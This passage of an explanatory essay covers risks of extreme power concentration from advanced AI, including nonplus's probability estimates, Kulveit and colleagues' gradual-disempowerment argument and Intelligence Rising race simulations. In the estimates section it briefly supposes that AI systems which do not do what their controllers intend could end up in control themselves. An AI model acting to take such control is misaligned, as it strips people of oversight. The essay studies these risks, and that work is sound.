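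Measured acceleration is much smaller than the figures in the table. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the earlier pace, which could help a company win customers but probably not defeat an army. Chip shortages and copying could also keep the gap small, though a company might hide its lead by keeping its best model secret.

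Linch, a reader, commented on Cotra's article that governments would more likely nationalise AI companies, partly or fully. The executive branch would then control the leading models' goals and release dates. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions makes this more plausible, and Stead and Hobbs call that dispute "a warning shot". As Linch recognises, nationalisation would bring its own risk of concentrated power. It could replace an unaccountable company head with a few officials who also controlled an army.

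A government can't stop a company whose progress it doesn't know about. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An independent party would have to check compliance with both rules. The first rule would conflict with withholding a model because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level, but a closer race would leave each less time for safety work.

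### One writer's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on 26 November, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The post links to the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions held, these scenarios would add 0.5 × 23%, or 11.5 percentage points, to the overall probability. If the second assumption failed, AI systems might end up in control instead of any group of people.

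Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The explanation, which resembles Linch's, is that a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

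If that is right, even someone who believes that individuals will decide the outcome would need to add Xi, Trump and their successors to VandeHei's list of three company heads.

The estimates have wide ranges, and nonplus explains that they combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Such a model can make guesses consistent without making them accurate. Small differences in the guesses can also have large effects. If a route requires five steps, each with a probability of 0.6, the whole route has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 8%. Raising each step to 0.7 more than doubles that, to 17%.

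Other people's guesses differ a lot. A forum post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a probability of more than 50% that AI is leading towards stable autocracy by default. Its simulation suggests that the time to prevent this runs out around 2027. The 50% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because an autocracy could have far more than 25 people sharing control.

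Even the actual outcome would be weak evidence of whose judgement was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extreme concentration a probability of 23%, another gives it 50%, and it never happens. The first gave this result a probability of 77% and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the first by only about 1.5 to 1. Forecasters could show their skill sooner by predicting many smaller events, such as whether a government will take a controlling stake in an AI company by 2028, but a good record on those would still be only indirect evidence of their judgement about a situation with no precedent.

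The reasons behind nonplus's estimates are more useful than the numbers. For example, someone who doubts that a government would notice a company's growing power in time can tell which part of the estimate to change.

### Competition that leaves nobody in charge

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Like Davidson and colleagues, they think states have served their citizens partly because states needed them. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for taxes, labour and military service. Governments funded by oil revenue need their taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect in countries without oil.

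The two accounts differ over who gains the power that citizens lose. In the coups report it goes to a ruler or a company head. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make leaders hand over decisions to AI as well. A company whose managers review every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Politicians might keep their posts but depend on AI to recommend laws, draft them and even explain existing law. Both politicians and citizens could lose influence over important decisions.

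Governments could try to protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem from the economy to politics.

If they are right, everyone would eventually score near zero on the replacement test, including presidents and the heads of the largest companies, because any replacement would have to follow the same AI advice or lose to someone who did. The group approach would also work less well, since its records describe how people behaved when people made the decisions. Only the general idea that competition rewards some choices and punishes others would still apply.

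The argument needs competition to be strong, and a leader who is ahead can resist it for a while. Suppose a company has a three-month lead, and keeping human reviewers slows its progress by 20%. It loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so its head can keep the reviewers for

3 / 0.2 = 15 months

before a rival catches up. If the lead grows, as in Cotra's scenario, this freedom could last much longer. A law that required every company to keep reviewers would also remove the disadvantage, at least within one country. So the same company head could be nearly powerless in a close race and extremely powerful after winning it.

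*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that technology will advance without interruption. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, could interrupt it. An interruption might give governments time to change the rules. If they didn't, it would only delay the process, unless AI remained worse or more expensive than people at most kinds of work.

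Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. If both figures rose in every large company, whoever led it, that would support their account. If they rose only under certain leaders, that would suggest the people in charge still had a choice.

### Games about a race to advanced AI

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act out an AI race that has not happened yet. The games were played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences, with 20 to 60 players each, and the others usually had 8 to 12.

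Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep its choices secret. The race ends when one or more teams develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

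No team delayed deploying this final AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it in their own research. Several teams often finished on the same turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement.

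If about 40 games offered the choice to delay, and each was an independent test, seeing no delays would give 95% confidence that teams delay less than about 7% of the time. But the games were not independent, because the same three people ran them with similar rules, and most players came from social circles interested in AI. Players also faced no real consequences if the risks they took in the game turned out badly.

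The players' roles seem to have mattered more than their personal beliefs. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many of them knew the safety concerns well but still took the risk when they played a company in a race. Players on the Chinese government and company teams usually planned their moves together, though the facilitators had presented the teams as separate.

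There were exceptions. After a Republican won the presidency, the effect on existing agreements depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Almost every game also had at least one team that championed safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this could reflect a player's own views or a cynical attempt to win influence.

A role is hard to separate from what players believe about it. Most players were American or European, so their version of the Chinese government reflects their own ideas about China. The rules also influenced the results. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the slowness of governments in the games is partly an assumption. American teams had to pass extra checks to nationalise a company, and they usually formed partnerships instead, which often left the company to decide on deployment. Because of those extra checks, the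 partnerships are only weak evidence against Linch's prediction.

Organisers could separate the effect of people from that of roles by having the same people play several roles. Suppose Ann gives 30% of her research effort to safety when she plays a government and 10% when she plays a company, while Ben gives 34% and 14%. Changing the role then changes the share by 20 percentage points, while changing the player changes it by only 4. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied instead on the recollections of the three facilitators, who had completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games.

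A later experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), gave all players the same role. It paired them anonymously and at random, with each representing a company. Over at least five rounds, and ten on average, they could choose safe or unsafe development, and the player who had taken more steps by the end won. Players became more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. If unsafe steps were faster, cautious players would have fallen behind more often, so trailing players should have appeared safer. The opposite result suggests that a player's position in the race affected their choices, whatever their temperament.

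Events since 2024 allow a partial check on Intelligence Rising. In the games, American companies and their government often disagreed about autonomous weapons, and in quite a few the companies gave way in return for resources or favourable policies. A similar conflict has since arisen between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Such a conflict follows from what armies and companies want, so it could appear in the games, but they could not have shown which company would refuse. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its safety tests, it did something that no team had done at the end of a game. But Astra was one model in a series, so OpenAI gave up much less by shelving it than a team would have by forgoing the final move in a race.
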